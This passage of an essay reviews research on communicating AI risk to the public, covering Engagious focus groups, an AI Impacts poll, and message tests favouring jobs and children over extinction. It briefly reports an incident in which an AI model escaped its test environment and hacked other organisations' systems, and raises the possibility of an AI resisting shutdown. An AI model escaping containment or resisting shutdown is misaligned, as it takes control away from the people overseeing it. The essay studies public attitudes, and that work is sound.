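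The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The August script instead described a recent incident in which an AI model had escaped from its test environment and hacked other organisations' systems. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. The July groups had treated future catastrophes as conjecture, but in August both liberals and conservatives found them plausible.

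An incident like this counters the "just code" belief better than an analogy does, because an AI did something its developers had not intended. It is weaker evidence against the belief that people can switch an AI off, because a model can break out of a test environment and still stop when somebody cuts the power.

The groups were small, and Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. The August script differed in other ways. For example, it acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction, which may have made sceptical listeners more willing to hear the rest. The incident probably helped, but the groups can't show how much.

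Other evidence also suggests that appeals to authority are weak. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst, even worse than the dummy argument about music. One reader suggested that the text, which cited expert estimates of extinction risk such as 5%, may have lowered the answers of people who had started higher. The average starting estimate was 24%. Warnings from company leaders have another problem, since listeners may wonder why the leaders keep building something they consider so dangerous.

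Campaigners who mainly want regulation may care more that participants in the July groups supported all six proposed policies, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. The policies included government testing, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" in every AI company. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals in the August groups doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

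It is awkward for communicators to explain that an AI might resist shutdown and then offer a kill switch as part of the solution. They can argue that a well-designed switch is better than none, but listeners may go back to believing that control is guaranteed.

### Present harms or extinction

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction, because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Nobody has experienced an AI takeover, but most people can imagine losing a job or worrying about a lonely teenager. Internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction and rose only in August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots.

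To test the idea, they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages and asked which would make the person most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition, and which would make them least likely to. Messages about jobs did best and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk had the lowest score overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

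This method ranks messages against one another, so it doesn't measure how many people any theme would move. It also relies on people to predict what would make them act. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, often thinking it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues still want to reduce catastrophic risks. They plan for public anger about present harms to lead to safety tests, independent audits and legal liability, which governments can later use against greater dangers. They admit that this might not happen, and that legislators could stop at measures such as age limits for chatbots.

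One objection is that this leaves the three beliefs unchanged. A parent can campaign for safer chatbots while remaining certain that AI only follows its code and that engineers can always switch it off. That parent has no reason to ask whether the new safety tests check for escape attempts, and tests designed to protect children may not. If legislators share the parent's beliefs, perhaps nobody will add that check.

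The Engagious groups provide a partial answer, because participants supported testing and a kill switch even if they did not fear a catastrophe. Campaigners may not need to change anyone's beliefs to win support for measures that seem to involve little sacrifice from the public. But halting the development of superintelligence would require people to give up possible benefits, such as new medicines, to avoid a danger they may consider impossible.

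Campaigners can, however, talk about both present harms and future catastrophes. Drawing on the experiments with Hoes, Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'" The narrative that Engagious recommends begins with problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, continues with the escaped model, and then turns to future catastrophes and regulation. A randomised test could show whether this order works better than starting with extinction, and whether it changes what people believe about makers and control or only how worried they are.
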